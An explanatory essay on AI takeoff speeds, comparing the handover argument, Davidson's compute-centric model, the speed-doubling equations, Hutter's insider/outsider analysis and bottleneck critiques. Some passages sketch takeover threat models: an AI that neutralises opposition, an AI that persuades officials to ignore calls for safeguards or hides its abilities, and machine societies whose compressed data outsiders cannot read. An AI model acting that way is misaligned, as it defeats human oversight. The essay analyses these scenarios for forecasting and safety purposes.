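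He also asked whether a single slow step, such as journal editors approving papers, would prevent AI from ever doubling the speed of research in Christiano's sense. Christiano replied that he meant the output of the whole field, including its bottlenecks, and that he would have been wrong if those kept AI from ever doubling that output.

The handover argument works if AI's contribution grows continuously, but the two sides disagree about whether it does. AI could instead be like a locomotive without pistons, which is useless until somebody installs them. Still, the argument leaves supporters of the sudden view needing to explain why an AI just short of the threshold would be of so little use to the researchers working on it.

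Christiano accepts one exception to his argument. People might refuse to use AI for AI research, or be unable to, for reasons unrelated to its abilities. Capable systems would then accumulate unused, and he thinks a hard takeoff would be very likely if people later changed their minds. He finds this kind of friction a more plausible cause of a fast takeoff than a threshold in the technology.

### Davidson's compute-centric model

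Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, put numbers on the continuous view. Davidson estimated how long it would take to go from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. He weighted the tasks by their economic value in 2020 and counted what AI could do, whether or not companies had put it to use.

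The model ranks AI systems by effective compute, which combines the computing power used to train a system with the quality of its algorithms. Davidson assumes that abilities rise continuously with effective compute. He then has to estimate how much more effective compute the 100% system needs than the 20% one.

An earlier forecast from the same organisation had put human-level AI nearly twelve factors of ten above the systems of the time. Those systems seemed far from being able to do 20% of tasks, so Davidson subtracted three factors of ten to get an upper limit of nine. The brains of more and less able people differ by less than one factor of ten, which suggests a small gap. But language models had needed larger increases for what looked like smaller improvements. He settled on one to nine factors of ten, with the most weight around four.

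Two feedback loops then close the gap. Impressive demonstrations attract investors, who pay for larger training runs, and AI does a growing share of the research on algorithms and chips. Davidson gives a rough example of how strong the second loop could become. If 20,000 researchers double the efficiency of AI software in two years, the doubling takes 40,000 researcher-years. He assumes that by the time AI reaches human level, the easy discoveries will be gone and a doubling will require a hundred times as much work, or four million researcher-years. But a tenth of the computing power that trained the AI could run about 100 million copies of it. Dividing the work among those copies gives about two weeks for the first doubling, though Davidson estimates about a month.

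The copies can't speed up everything, because some tasks still need people, new chips or long training runs. The model represents this with a standard economic formula for machines that replace labour. Its parameter ρ is 1 if one input can fully replace another and negative if a shortage of one holds back the rest. Davidson uses −0.5. In a simplified version where people stay in their old jobs, unlimited AI labour on a share *s* of tasks multiplies output by at most 1/(1 − *s*)². The limit is about 1.6 times at 20% automation, 4 times at 50% and 100 times at 90%. Partial automation therefore brings a partial speedup, as Christiano's argument requires, but most of the gain comes when automation is nearly complete.

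Davidson ran the model many times with different values for its sixteen main parameters and about fifty lesser ones. His best guess was that AI would take about three years to go from 20% to 100%. In the middle scenario, effective compute at first grows about tenfold a year. Around 2040, AI takes over so much of the research that two years bring more progress than decades would have at the old pace. Davidson expected going from human-level AI to superintelligence to take one to twelve months, because human-level AI would multiply the effort going into software more than tenfold.

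Davidson assumed from the start that takeoff would be continuous, so the three-year figure is an estimate of how long such a takeoff would last, not evidence that it will happen that way. He acknowledges that somebody might discover a much better approach to AI that makes the arguments about compute irrelevant. The explosion in the model is fairly robust to changes in single parameters, but it disappears under the more conservative set of assumptions in the interactive version.

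The model's dates have become outdated faster than its mechanism. Davidson guessed that investors would recognize AI's importance around 2034, which looked far too late within months of publication. *Takeoff speeds update*, by another author, used newer evidence to move the model's date for full automation of the economy from around 2040 to 2030. Even so, a later comment on Davidson's post *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* called the model "still (unfortunately) the world's best".

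In a later paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) model only improvements in software, starting from AI that can do all AI research without people. Their main inputs are the initial speedup, the returns to research, how far software is from its limits, and how much is lost when many researchers work in parallel. The paper leaves out most of the earlier model's treatment of investment and automation in the wider economy, including the measure that ran from 20% to 100% of tasks.

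### Why "slow" misleads

Christiano argues in his essay that a slower takeoff means faster progress before superintelligence. He compares two curves of AI progress that reach superintelligence at the same date, one gradual and one sudden. The gradual curve is higher at every earlier date, so anyone who expects a slow takeoff should expect AI to have larger effects sooner.

The term "slow takeoff" can mislead, because the end of one would still be fast. Christiano has described it as like the industrial revolution but ten to a hundred times faster. Scott Alexander, who had used the term himself, later compared Davidson's forecast to the face of Mount Everest, where each point is only slightly higher than the next but the slope is still very steep. Sam Altman's phrase "gentle singularity" can mislead in the same way.

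A smooth takeoff can be short, so "smooth" and "sharp", the terms some writers prefer, don't describe how long a takeoff lasts. Suppose the first AI that transforms the economy takes 3 × 10³³ operations to train and superintelligence takes 10³⁴. If training runs grow a little more than threefold a year, superintelligence arrives only a year after the first system, even if no single step is large. "Long" and "short" describe the duration better, though people easily confuse them with long and short timelines, which refer to how far away powerful AI is.

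Yudkowsky considered Christiano's comparison of the two curves disingenuous because Christiano treated the date at which superintelligence becomes possible as common ground, when each side's estimate of that date depends on its beliefs about how AI improves. On the graph Yudkowsky considered correct, the slow curve starts to rise only a little before the fast one peaks, and it peaks later. Seen from 2021, the slow view would then mean large effects later, not sooner.

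Davidson's work supports the reply that, if the technical requirements stay the same, useful early AI does bring later systems closer. The earlier forecast, which left out AI's help with AI research, had a median of 2052 for human-level AI, and Davidson's model, which includes it, gave 2043. But Yudkowsky is right that forecasters who expect a long period of rapid growth first, and see an economy growing at 3%, have reason to expect superintelligence later than those who expect no such period. Christiano's graph compares two possible worlds with the same arrival date, so it is misleading as a picture of what the two camps predict.

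### Whether output would show a takeoff in time

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo objects that world output may respond too late to be useful. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, he argues that people should care most about the point of no return, when they lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. AI would cause both faster growth and the point of no return, but the two could depend on different AI abilities and follow them after different delays, so anyone who expects them to happen at the same time has to explain why.

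He gives several ways the point of no return could come earlier. To speed up the whole economy, AI must be cheaper than the workers it replaces, and companies must design products, test them and build factories. A single AI that costs a million dollars a day could still be worth running as the power behind a political faction. Governments in a cold war might keep their best systems off the market. An AI might not need to take power if it could persuade people in power to ignore calls for more safeguards.

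The test can therefore be wrong in both directions. In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, everybody sees AI coming and there are plenty of small failures to learn from, but new technology takes years to spread. By the time it does, research is far ahead, and growth goes from 3% to 300% without a period at 30%. This takeoff is gradual in most ways that matter, but it fails the test for a slow takeoff. In another scenario, a government combines the country's largest computing centres and produces a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AI quickly neutralises its opposition but is too expensive to transform the economy at once, so output doubles over four years before it doubles in one, and the takeoff counts as slow.

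Kokotajlo would instead judge a takeoff by the conditions before the point of no return. He would call it slower if, by then, there have been warning failures, many people are worried, several different projects and kinds of AI are involved, and the world has already become strange. These criteria are vaguer than Christiano's test, but they fit the purpose of such a test better.

Kokotajlo's historical example is European colonisation. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans, while world output still seemed to be on its ancient trend. A commenter replied that growth was already unusual by then. Britain's population grew at about 0.14% a year from 1000 to 1500 and at 0.39% over the next two centuries. Even 0.14% was fast. At that rate, the world's population would have grown about 4,000-fold from 5000 BC to AD 1000,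 whereas common estimates put the increase nearer fiftyfold. Kokotajlo conceded that the example supported him less than he had thought, but he still thought a gap between growth and the point of no return was plausible.

Another problem is that the way statisticians measure output can hide large differences in technology. Suppose AI makes half of a fixed basket of goods ten times cheaper and doesn't change the price of the other half. The same money then buys about 1.8 times as many baskets. If that half becomes 10,000 times cheaper instead, the same money buys almost twice as many.

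Christiano has described how his own test could fail even if AI crossed no threshold. Investment in AI research might never exceed 1% of the economy, leaving AI companies only about that large when takeoff begins. A sector that makes up 1% of output adds only about one percentage point to growth in the year it doubles. AI could therefore be improving along a hyperbola while growth in world output still looked normal.

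This makes the revenue of AI companies a better early sign than world output. In 2022 Christiano predicted that by the time AI doubled the pace of AI research, similar systems would be producing at least hundreds of billions of dollars of value a year in other fields. His median guess was about a trillion, which is only around 1% of world output. Kokotajlo also thinks AI companies' share prices are a significantly better measure than GDP, though still not a great one, since they also would not reflect abilities that an AI was hiding or a government was hoarding.

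## Growth measured in human time and in machine time

A smooth takeoff can still look sudden to people, because fast machines do more work than people in the same calendar time. Machine time measures this work, with one machine-year equal to the work a human-speed researcher does in a year. A machine researcher running at sixteen times human speed completes sixteen machine-years of work per calendar year, so progress that is steady in machine time can be explosive in calendar time.

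### The speed-doubling argument

The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff made an early version of the argument in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). The cost of a given amount of computing was then halving about every four years, and he reasoned that once machines did as much computer science as people, it would halve every two years.

His model tracks the size of the computer science community, *c*, which includes machines, and the computing power a dollar buys, *x*. Both start at 1. *R* is yearly spending on artificial researchers.

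dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

The first equation describes buying researchers, who get cheaper as computing does. The second makes the percentage growth of *x* proportional to the size of the community, and setting *A* to (ln 2)/4 gives the usual four-year doubling when *c* stays at 1. Together, they make *c* reach infinity on a finite date for any positive *R*. Solomonoff calculates that this takes 4.62 years if a year's spending at the starting price buys as much research capacity as the whole human community has. With a tenth of that spending it takes 11.11 years, and with a hundredth it takes 21.51 years, which is less than five times as long as with the full amount. An exact solution brings each date forward by about a tenth of a year.

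Solomonoff did not take the infinity literally. He wrote that an infinity in science usually means the equations have stopped being valid. But he thought it very likely that research capacity would grow at least a hundredfold during the 11 years of his middle case. He compared the effect to receiving relativity, aeroplanes, nuclear weapons, lasers and computers all in the same year.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's version, from the 1996 essay *Staring at the Singularity*, relies on faster researchers, whereas Solomonoff's relied on more of them. Yudkowsky supposes that computing speed doubles with every two years of researchers' work, and that the researchers are machines running on the computers they design. Two calendar years after the machines match people, their speed doubles. They do the next two years' worth of work in one calendar year, the next in six months, and the next in three, and the whole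 series adds up to four years. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, calls this a "speed explosion". He also notes that the essay is now labelled "obsolete" and that Yudkowsky's later work does not endorse its argument from hardware trends.

Adding researchers has a different effect from speeding them up. Yudkowsky (2008) remarks in *Sustained Strong Recursion* that ten thousand people can't do in one year what a hundred can do in a hundred years. Solomonoff thought machines might escape this problem. In an afterthought to his paper, he suggested that *n* times the capacity in a single machine would produce much more than *n* times the science, because the machine's parts could share everything they had, while human colleagues have to rely on talking.

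Yudkowsky's argument met objections as soon as he posted it to a mailing list. Robin Hanson (1996) replied that computing power is not the same as smartness and that Yudkowsky needed a more detailed argument for a doubling every two *subjective* years (years as the researchers experience them). Eugene Leitl (1996) denied even the ordinary two-year doubling. He wrote that memory bandwidth was hardly rising, and he expected progress to come in jumps, with a long wait once chipmakers reached the limits of printing circuits with light.

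*Sustained Strong Recursion* partly answers Hanson's second point. Human researchers have always thought at the same speed, so calendar time and thinking time have passed together. The history of Moore's law therefore fits a doubling every eighteen months of calendar time and a doubling every eighteen months of thinking time equally well. Yudkowsky prefers the second reading because better chips come from thinking. That seems right, but it makes the argument's central assumption depend on a judgement about causes, which the historical record can't confirm.

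Yudkowsky also answers the claim that Moore's law already feeds on itself because engineers design chips on computers. He guesses that if Intel's engineers had sealed computers from ten years in the future, the next doubling would take seventeen months instead of eighteen. With computers from ten years in the past, it might take nineteen. But if the engineers were themselves software running on the chips, chips six doublings ahead would make them work 64 times as fast. A commenter objected that nobody could simulate a modern chip on 1998 hardware, and Yudkowsky replied that Intel would simply link up more of the old machines. Neither had figures from a chipmaker, but the example shows that the feedback is much stronger when faster computers also make the researchers faster.

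Yudkowsky calls the scenario unrealistic. It puts a whole civilisation inside its own computers without explaining how the civilisation got there, and it leaves out smarter minds, which he considers the interesting part.

### One curve on two clocks

In the 1996 version, speed stays constant during each period and then jumps. A smooth curve through the same points makes the two clocks easier to compare. The smooth version below is an illustrative calculation, although *Sustained Strong Recursion* arrives at a curve of the same shape.

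Let *t* be the number of calendar years since machines matched people, *T* the four years that the whole process takes, and *M* the speed of machine researchers relative to human ones:

M = T/(T − t)

Machine time, τ, is the running total of machine speed over calendar time:

τ = ∫ M dt = T · ln(T/(T − t))

The fraction inside the logarithm is *M* itself, so turning the equation round gives machine speed in terms of machine time:

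M = e^(τ/T)

People do one year's work per calendar year throughout. A machine-year takes 1/*M* of a calendar year, so people do e^(−τ/T) of a year's work per machine-year.

| Calendar years since machines matched people | Time left before *T* | Machine speed (human = 1) | Machine-years worked so far | Human work done during one machine-year at that speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 years | 1 | 0 | 1 year |
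| 2 | 2 years | 2 | 2.8 | 6 months |
| 3 | 1 year | 4 | 5.5 | 3 months |
| 3.5 | 6 months | 8 | 8.3 | 46 days |
| 3.75 | 3 months | 16 | 11.1 | 23 days |

Machine speed grows hyperbolically in calendar time and becomes infinite at *T*, but in machine time it grows exponentially, doubling every 2.8 machine-years, and never becomes infinite. Human progress is steady in calendar time, but the amount made per machine-year shrinks exponentially, so a person could correctly say that human research continues as before while a machine correctly records it falling toward zero.

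A doubling takes 2.8 machine-years on the smooth curve, compared with two in Yudkowsky's steps, because machines on the smooth curve benefit from each improvement immediately and so get more done in the same calendar period. If a smooth doubling took two machine-years, *T* would be 2/ln 2, or about 2.9 years.

After ten doublings, machines run at 1,024 times human speed and 1.4 days remain before *T*. The rise from 32 to 1,024 times human speed takes about 44 days, which people would find sudden although the curve has no jump. For the machines, those 44 days amount to nearly 14 years of work. Computers double in speed five times in that period, a slower pace than Moore's law maintained for decades.

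Machine time builds up slowly on this curve. One second before *T*, each machine researcher has worked for only about 75 machine-years, and the infinite remainder falls within the last second. *What about the Singularity?* gives an example in which researchers go home for the weekend and leave behind a human-level AI that runs a million times as fast as they do. When they come back 72 hours later, it has had over 8,200 years to think. On the smooth curve, machines reach that speed only about two minutes before *T*. The example therefore requires a jump rather than just a steep curve, because the AI must already be that fast when it reaches human level.

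### The falling human share

In the speed-doubling argument, machines do all the relevant research from the start. In the handover equation, da/dt = h + ra, people (*h*) and AI itself (*ra*) both improve AI. If AI starts from nothing, so that a(0) = 0, the solution is:

a = (h/r)(e^(rt) − 1)

da/dt = h · e^(rt)

People still contribute *h* of the total *h* · e^(rt), so their share of progress is e^(−rt). This share starts at 100% and falls smoothly towards zero.

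People contribute the same amount each year, but if *r* is 35% a year, their share of current progress halves about every two years and falls to about 3% after ten. Their share of all progress since the start is then about 11%, because they did most of the early work.

This result assumes constant human effort. If human effort grows more slowly than *r*, the share still goes to zero, but later. If it grows faster than *r*, the share settles at 1 − r/g, where *g* is the growth rate of the effort. With an *r* of 35%, human effort would have to grow at 70% a year for people to keep half of the progress, and no human workforce could do that for long.

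A similar model by the roboticist Hans Moravec ends in a singularity instead of exponential growth. Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, assumes that each addition to the world's knowledge, *W*, multiplies computer speed, *V*, so that V = e^W. He scales the quantities to avoid constants and considers three cases:

| Who adds to knowledge | Equation | Computer speed |
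|---|---|---|
| People alone, at a steady pace | dW/dt = 1 | e^t (exponential) |
| Computers alone | dW/dt = V | −1/t (hyperbolic, infinite at t = 0) |
| Both | dW/dt = 1 + V | 1/(e^(−t) − 1) (roughly exponential at first, infinite at t = 0) |

Moravec considered the last case the most realistic. He did not calculate how much of the work computers do at each point, but this follows from his formula. Their share is V/(1 + V), which simplifies to e^t, so it grows exponentially until it reaches 100% at the singularity. If people alone would double computer speed every two years, computers do about 3% of the work ten years before the singularity, 6% eight years before, 12.5% six years before, 25% four years before, and 50% two years before.

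People would get very different amounts of warning under the two continuous models. In the handover equation, the human share falls fastest at the beginning. In Moravec's combined case, people still do three-quarters of the research four years before the singularity, and many of them could reasonably feel that little had changed. The machine share would be a better warning, because its doubling time stays constant.

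### Hutter's insiders and outsiders

In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), Marcus Hutter, an AI researcher known for a mathematical theory of intelligence, asks who would notice an intelligence explosion. He imagines a society of software minds in a virtual world, whom he calls insiders, and ordinary, unaccelerated people, whom he calls outsiders.

Suppose extra computing power speeds up the whole virtual world uniformly, both the minds in it and their surroundings. The minds can't detect the change from inside, because every clock they could check has sped up by the same factor as their thoughts, and inventions seem to arrive at the normal rate. They can notice it only if they can observe the outside world, which seems to slow down. If computing power grows hyperbolically, the minds experience an endless future within a finite stretch of calendar time, and the outside world appears to slow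 almost to a halt.

People outside would then seem slower to the insiders, but not dumber. If someone outside takes five seconds to answer a question, an insider running at 1,024 times human speed experiences a wait of 85 minutes, but the answer is just as good.

Hutter compares this to falling into a black hole, with the roles reversed. An astronaut who falls in reaches the centre in finite time by her own watch, while a distant observer sees her slow down and never cross the horizon. In a speed explosion, outsiders reach the singularity in finite time by their own watches, while insiders never reach it, because machine time is infinite at *T*. Hutter's comparison concerns only how the two groups measure time, not prediction, as Vinge's does.

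Outsiders at first see robots in factories building ever better computers to the insiders' designs, and play a smaller and smaller part in the work themselves. For a while they can record what happens inside and replay it in slow motion, but they fall further behind, since a single day at sixteen times human speed takes sixteen days to watch. Eventually their recording equipment can't keep up either, and they can measure only coarse statistics. Insiders could slow down to talk to them, but a human brain can absorb only a limited amount. Adding artificial parts to the brain would help only until those parts did nearly all the thinking.

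Hutter also uses information theory to argue that an outsider might not recognize a fast, efficient society as intelligent. Such a society has good reasons to compress its data, and perfectly compressed data looks like random noise to anyone who can't decode it. The outsider might therefore see only an odd physical process.

The danger to outsiders depends on where the computing power comes from. In an inward explosion, insiders turn a fixed amount of matter into better and better computers, and outsiders can watch from a safe distance. In an outward explosion, insiders turn more and more matter into computers, so outsiders must compete with them for resources and can probably only flee, which may eventually stop working. Hutter described the growth of his own time as a mixture of both.

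So perhaps neither group would perceive an intelligence explosion, and Hutter asks in what sense one would have happened. This puzzle applies to the final stage but matters less for the years before it. On the smooth curve, machines take two years to go from human speed to twice human speed, and another year to reach four times human speed. Outsiders could follow much of what happened in those years, and they would notice new products and higher electricity bills.

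In *Hutter on Singularity*, Hanson makes a similar objection from history. Foragers living near farmers, and farmers living near industrial cities, found the faster society harder to understand as it sped up, but there was no sharp boundary where understanding became impossible. Old ways of life also continued while the new economy doubled many times. Both examples support a gradual loss of understanding, though the people in the faster societies still thought at human speed.

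Insiders would also fail to notice the acceleration only if all minds sped up equally, and Hutter grants that a real society would contain a mixture of faster and slower minds. If the extra computing power went into more minds instead of faster ones, as in Solomonoff's equations, nobody would think faster. Insiders would then see inventions arrive more and more quickly, because they would have more and more colleagues.

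### Speed is not intelligence

Chalmers treats speed explosions and intelligence explosions as logically independent but thinks they work well together. In his example, each generation of machines takes two subjective years to build a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. After ten generations, the machines are 1,024 times as fast and, if intelligence can be measured on such a scale, about 2.6 times as intelligent. An infinite series of generations would take four calendar years.

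Hutter doubts that the two are so easy to combine. If a mind speeds up and its surroundings don't, it has more time to think about each observation but fewer observations to think about. If the surroundings speed up instead, the mind gets more information for each decision but less time to use it. Both changes can improve decisions, but he expects the improvement from each to be limited. For example, a thousand years of thought about a single photograph would probably not produce a thousand times as much knowledge as one year.

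Some problems have a best possible solution that more speed cannot improve. Noughts and crosses has a perfect strategy that a child can learn. Chess has one too, but finding it by searching every possible game to its end would take far more computation than anyone could carry out. Hutter's formal measure of intelligence, which averages an agent's performance across all computable environments, also has a maximum. The agent that reaches it, AIXI, is a mathematical ideal that no real computer can run.

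Chess also shows how a choice of scale can create a singularity. Suppose a program's strength, *I*, rises steadily over a year from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect play. Measured as 1/(1 − *I*), its strength becomes infinite at the end of the year, although the program plays the same games. Hutter finds the original scale more natural. Anyone who claims that intelligence will grow hyperbolically has to explain why their scale is the right one. Speed doesn't have this problem because it has an obvious unit.

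Hutter doubts that people are close to the maximum intelligence but says he can't rule it out. He points out that humans are more intelligent than dogs, not just faster. He still expects that this century may well see a technological explosion that deserves the name singularity. Chalmers, replying to the 26 commentaries on his article, counted Hutter's among only about four that wholeheartedly supported the idea.

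Even without any gain in intelligence, a research community that did a century of ordinary human work in a year would transform technology, provided the work was mostly thinking.

### Changing the assumptions

The four-year figure depends on the claim that every doubling of speed takes the same amount of work. Yudkowsky inferred this from the equal time between past doublings, which would be reasonable only if the amount of research per year had been constant. But the chip industry's effort was growing, so later doublings took more work than earlier ones.

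The relevant quantity is the returns to research, which here means the number of times speed doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. Suppose computing speed had doubled every two years under human researchers. Machines then take over at the same pace, and from that point only their speed changes, not their number. A short calculation gives very different outcomes, depending on how fast human effort had been growing:

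| Human research effort had been | Returns to research | Computing speed after machines take over |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | Rising without limit | Infinite after 2.9 years |
| Doubling every 4 years | 2 | Infinite after 5.8 years |
| Doubling every 3 years | 1.5 | Infinite after 8.7 years |
| Doubling every 2 years | 1 | Exponential, still doubling every 2 years |
| Doubling every year | 0.5 | Linear, with doublings that take 2.9, 5.8 and 11.5 years |

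The same two-year doubling in the past is therefore compatible with a singularity, no change, or a slowdown. This is probably the weakest point of the original argument, and it makes Hanson's second objection precise.

Moravec ran into the same boundary from another direction. He called V = e^W "surely too optimistic", since new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete. When he tried weaker assumptions, the singularity survived if speed grew as the square of knowledge, but simple proportionality gave only exponential growth. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, later solved the cases in between. The equation dx/dt = x^((n+1)/n), starting from x = 1, has the solution:

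x = (n/(n − t))^n

The curve becomes infinite at t = n, so any exponent above 1 produces a singularity, but it may be far off. For a quantity that starts out growing at 3% a year, one unit of *t* is about 33 years. The singularity is then 33 years away with an exponent of 2 and 333 years away with an exponent of 1.1. With an exponent of 1.01 it is more than three thousand years away, and for most of that time the curve would be very hard to tell from an exponential.

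*Re: Hans Moravec*, a 1999 mailing-list reply, is more critical of these growth equations. It quotes a reader who expected diminishing returns and friction between growing numbers of computers and people, and adds that the equations in effect try to reinvent fifty years of economic research on growth. That criticism is fair for the early models, which leave out wages, factories and investors, but they are still useful for showing which assumption produces the infinity.

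The speed-doubling argument also assumes that research never has to wait for the outside world. Yudkowsky's scenario includes robots and sensors that speed up together with the researchers. Suppose each doubling instead required a fixed calendar delay for building and testing hardware. With a one-month delay, ten doublings take 4.8 years instead of four, and growth becomes exponential, eventually doubling about once a month. With a one-year delay, ten doublings take 14 years, and growth settles at one doubling a year. Either delay prevents infinite growth in finite time, but only the longer one gives people much time to react. For those who expect bottlenecks, the main issue is how long such delays are in real research.

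Delays in thinking, by contrast, get shorter in calendar time as the thinkers speed up. *Sustained Strong Recursion* considers a ten-year period in which chip designers have no good ideas and computers stop improving. For machine researchers running at sixteen times human speed, the same period would last seven and a half calendar months, and at 1,024 times it would last under four days.

Hutter and Chalmers both accept that physics must stop the curve somewhere, but a high ceiling on speed would change little. If machines could never exceed a million times human speed, they would follow the curve until two minutes before *T* and then continue at that speed. A ceiling of 32 times human speed would stop them 46 days before *T*, and the most sudden part of the rise would never happen. Hutter and Chalmers think the ultimate limits are far above present computers and human brains, but engineers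 may get stuck much lower down, as Leitl expected. Solomonoff noted that computing had kept getting cheaper only because radically new technologies replaced old ones, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits. He could foresee several more, but admitted that he had only faith, based on past performance, that others would follow.

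## The case that bottlenecks prevent a singularity of either kind

People who expect bottlenecks to prevent a singularity can still believe that machines will become more intelligent than people. The computer scientist Toby Walsh, who wrote *The Singularity May Never Be Near* in 2016, is an example. Yampolskiy (2017) notes in *The Singularity May Be Near* that Walsh argued only that superhuman intelligence might not lead to runaway growth, not that AI would fail to reach it. One of Walsh's arguments, which *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) summarises, is that nothing obvious makes the human level a threshold for rapid self-improvement. One answer is Christiano's handover argument, that the human level is roughly where machines can take over research from people. But the machines would still face whatever had been slowing the research down.

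Some bottlenecks could stop acceleration for good. Others could only delay it, or hide it from economic statistics while it continued.

### Thorstad's doubts about sustained growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad disputes the claim that the general intelligence of self-improving machines will grow at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human and control humanity's future. He grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level, but he doubts that accelerating growth would last.

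Many quantities accelerate for a while and then slow down. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a famous model from 1960 projected that it would become infinite by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and Thorstad cites a United Nations projection that population will level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Similarly, according to *AGI Safety Literature Review*, Theodore Modis argued that a logistic curve, which rises steeply and then flattens, fits Kurzweil's data better than an exponential and puts the peak rate of change around 1990.

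Thorstad's first reason for doubt is that growth this fast for this long would be extraordinary, so the claim that it will happen needs strong evidence. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold gain would take twenty years, while in one of Bostrom's examples it takes less than eighteen months.

Thorstad's second reason is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. American regulators approved more than forty drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one per billion in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Moore's law continued from 1971 to 2014 only because the chip industry kept increasing its research effort, while the productivity of that research fell eighteenfold. Artificial researchers might cope better with a large stock of knowledge, but he argues that they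 would also run out of easy ideas.

The eighteenfold fall is weaker evidence against an intelligence explosion than it seems, because it was spread over many doublings. At one doubling every two years, chip performance doubled between 21 and 22 times in that period, so each doubling took only about 14% more work than the one before. Suppose machines did the research, and each doubling of chip performance also doubled the amount they could do. Each doubling would then take about 57% as long as the last, and progress would accelerate sharply. This calculation assumes that extra machine researchers are as useful as the first ones, and that only thinking limits the speed of research. Whether diminishing returns would stop an intelligence explosion or only slow it depends on how steep they are in AI research, and chips are only a rough guide to that.

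Thorstad's third reason is bottlenecks. If programmers can eliminate nine-tenths of a program's running time but can't reduce the rest, the program can become at most ten times as fast. The same applies to improving AI, which includes mining materials, building factories and generating electricity. Thorstad thinks people may well speed all of these up, but won't make them thousands of times faster overnight.

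Physical limits are the fourth obstacle. The best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, chips overheat if they draw too much power, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars. Such limits will certainly stop acceleration eventually. But they rule out a singularity only if they do so before machines have changed the world beyond recognition, and Thorstad doesn't calculate at what point they would.

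His last reason is that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration that found this pattern in all five. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

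Chess and Go are weaker evidence than they seem, because their Elo scale is logarithmic. Each 400 points multiplies the expected odds of winning by ten, so linear growth in Elo is exponential growth in those odds. Walsh used the same observation against the singularity, since growth that looks exponential on one measure can look linear on another. Weather forecasting is better evidence for Thorstad, because small errors in the starting data grow exponentially. Every few extra days of useful forecast therefore require several times the precision, however clever the forecaster is. But a speed explosion doesn't depend on how intelligence grows with computing power.

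### His replies to Chalmers and Bostrom

Chalmers's argument for an intelligence explosion depends on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a machine 10% more intelligent than its designer can build another that is 10% more intelligent still, the gains compound. In support, Chalmers says that the relatively small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person led to a large difference in what they designed, a computer rather than nothing of importance.

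Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the very beginning of computing, when good ideas were still easy to find, so it can't show that the thesis will still hold after many rounds of improvement. He also says Chalmers treats intelligence and design ability as the same thing. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, but they were much worse at designing computers. Chalmers could restate the thesis in terms of design ability alone, but the example would still fail, because it isn't obvious that Turing's machines could design anything.

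Bostrom gives more detailed reasons why recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving a system further, might stay low. The first human-level AI might be a computer emulation of a brain, which programmers could quickly simplify. An AI could also improve by absorbing the Library of Congress or running on more hardware. Thorstad finds such improvements plausible but sees no reason to expect them to continue until AI reaches superintelligence. He points out that humanity already has the Library of Congress, and that it has improved our abilities only to a limited extent. Bostrom also suggests that a single clever insight might be enough, but Thorstad considers this a restatement of the hope without evidence for it.

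His strongest argument is against Bostrom's use of Moore's law. To get hyperbolic growth, Bostrom supposes that a system's capacity doubles every eighteen months under roughly constant effort, which would mean recalcitrance falls as capacity rises. Bostrom considers this roughly in line with past hardware and software progress. But effort in the chip industry was far from constant, and doubling hardware doesn't double intelligence. Once both are accounted for, recalcitrance seems to have risen. This removes Bostrom's evidence for hyperbolic growth, though his formula still allows it if effort divided by recalcitrance rises faster than intelligence does.

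### A smaller explosion

The best reply to Thorstad, *What remains of the singularity hypothesis*, accepts that the most extreme takeoff scenarios are highly improbable but argues that self-improvement could plausibly change AI's abilities in ways that matter for safety within a short time. Thorstad's own example shows that this would take little acceleration. A bottleneck that limits the speedup to tenfold would still allow thirty years of research progress in three years, so the transition would still happen even if growth then levelled off permanently.

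Thorstad replies that people who worry about a slower or smaller takeoff have more to prove, because competitors and governments would have more time to respond, and it would be less obvious that a machine with ordinary skills, such as hacking and persuasion, could destroy humanity. That is a fair reply about catastrophe, but it doesn't rule out very rapid progress.

Defenders also question whether the burden of proof is as heavy as Thorstad thinks. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, an earlier report for Coefficient Giving, Tom Davidson looked for economic grounds to dismiss explosive growth this century and found no good ones. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth* describes two ways automation could offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Progress in one field can speed up research in others, and higher output can pay for more research.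 Both effects make explosive growth possible, but they may not be strong enough to cause it.

### Weak links

The economist Charles Jones has developed a theory of growth based on bottlenecks. He builds on the O-ring model, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. When tasks complement one another, the worst-performed task limits the overall result. Jones (2026) observes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that people today have 100 million times as many transistors on their desktops as in the 1970s, but are not 100 million times more productive. Computers can invert matrices very quickly, for example, but people still have to decide which ones to invert.

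Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, calculate what would happen if machines performed some tasks without limit. The result depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. At zero, tasks must be combined in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. At 1 or above, no task is essential, and unlimited output of one makes total output unlimited. Between the two, if the automated tasks originally account for a share *s* of GDP, then:

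new output / old output = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

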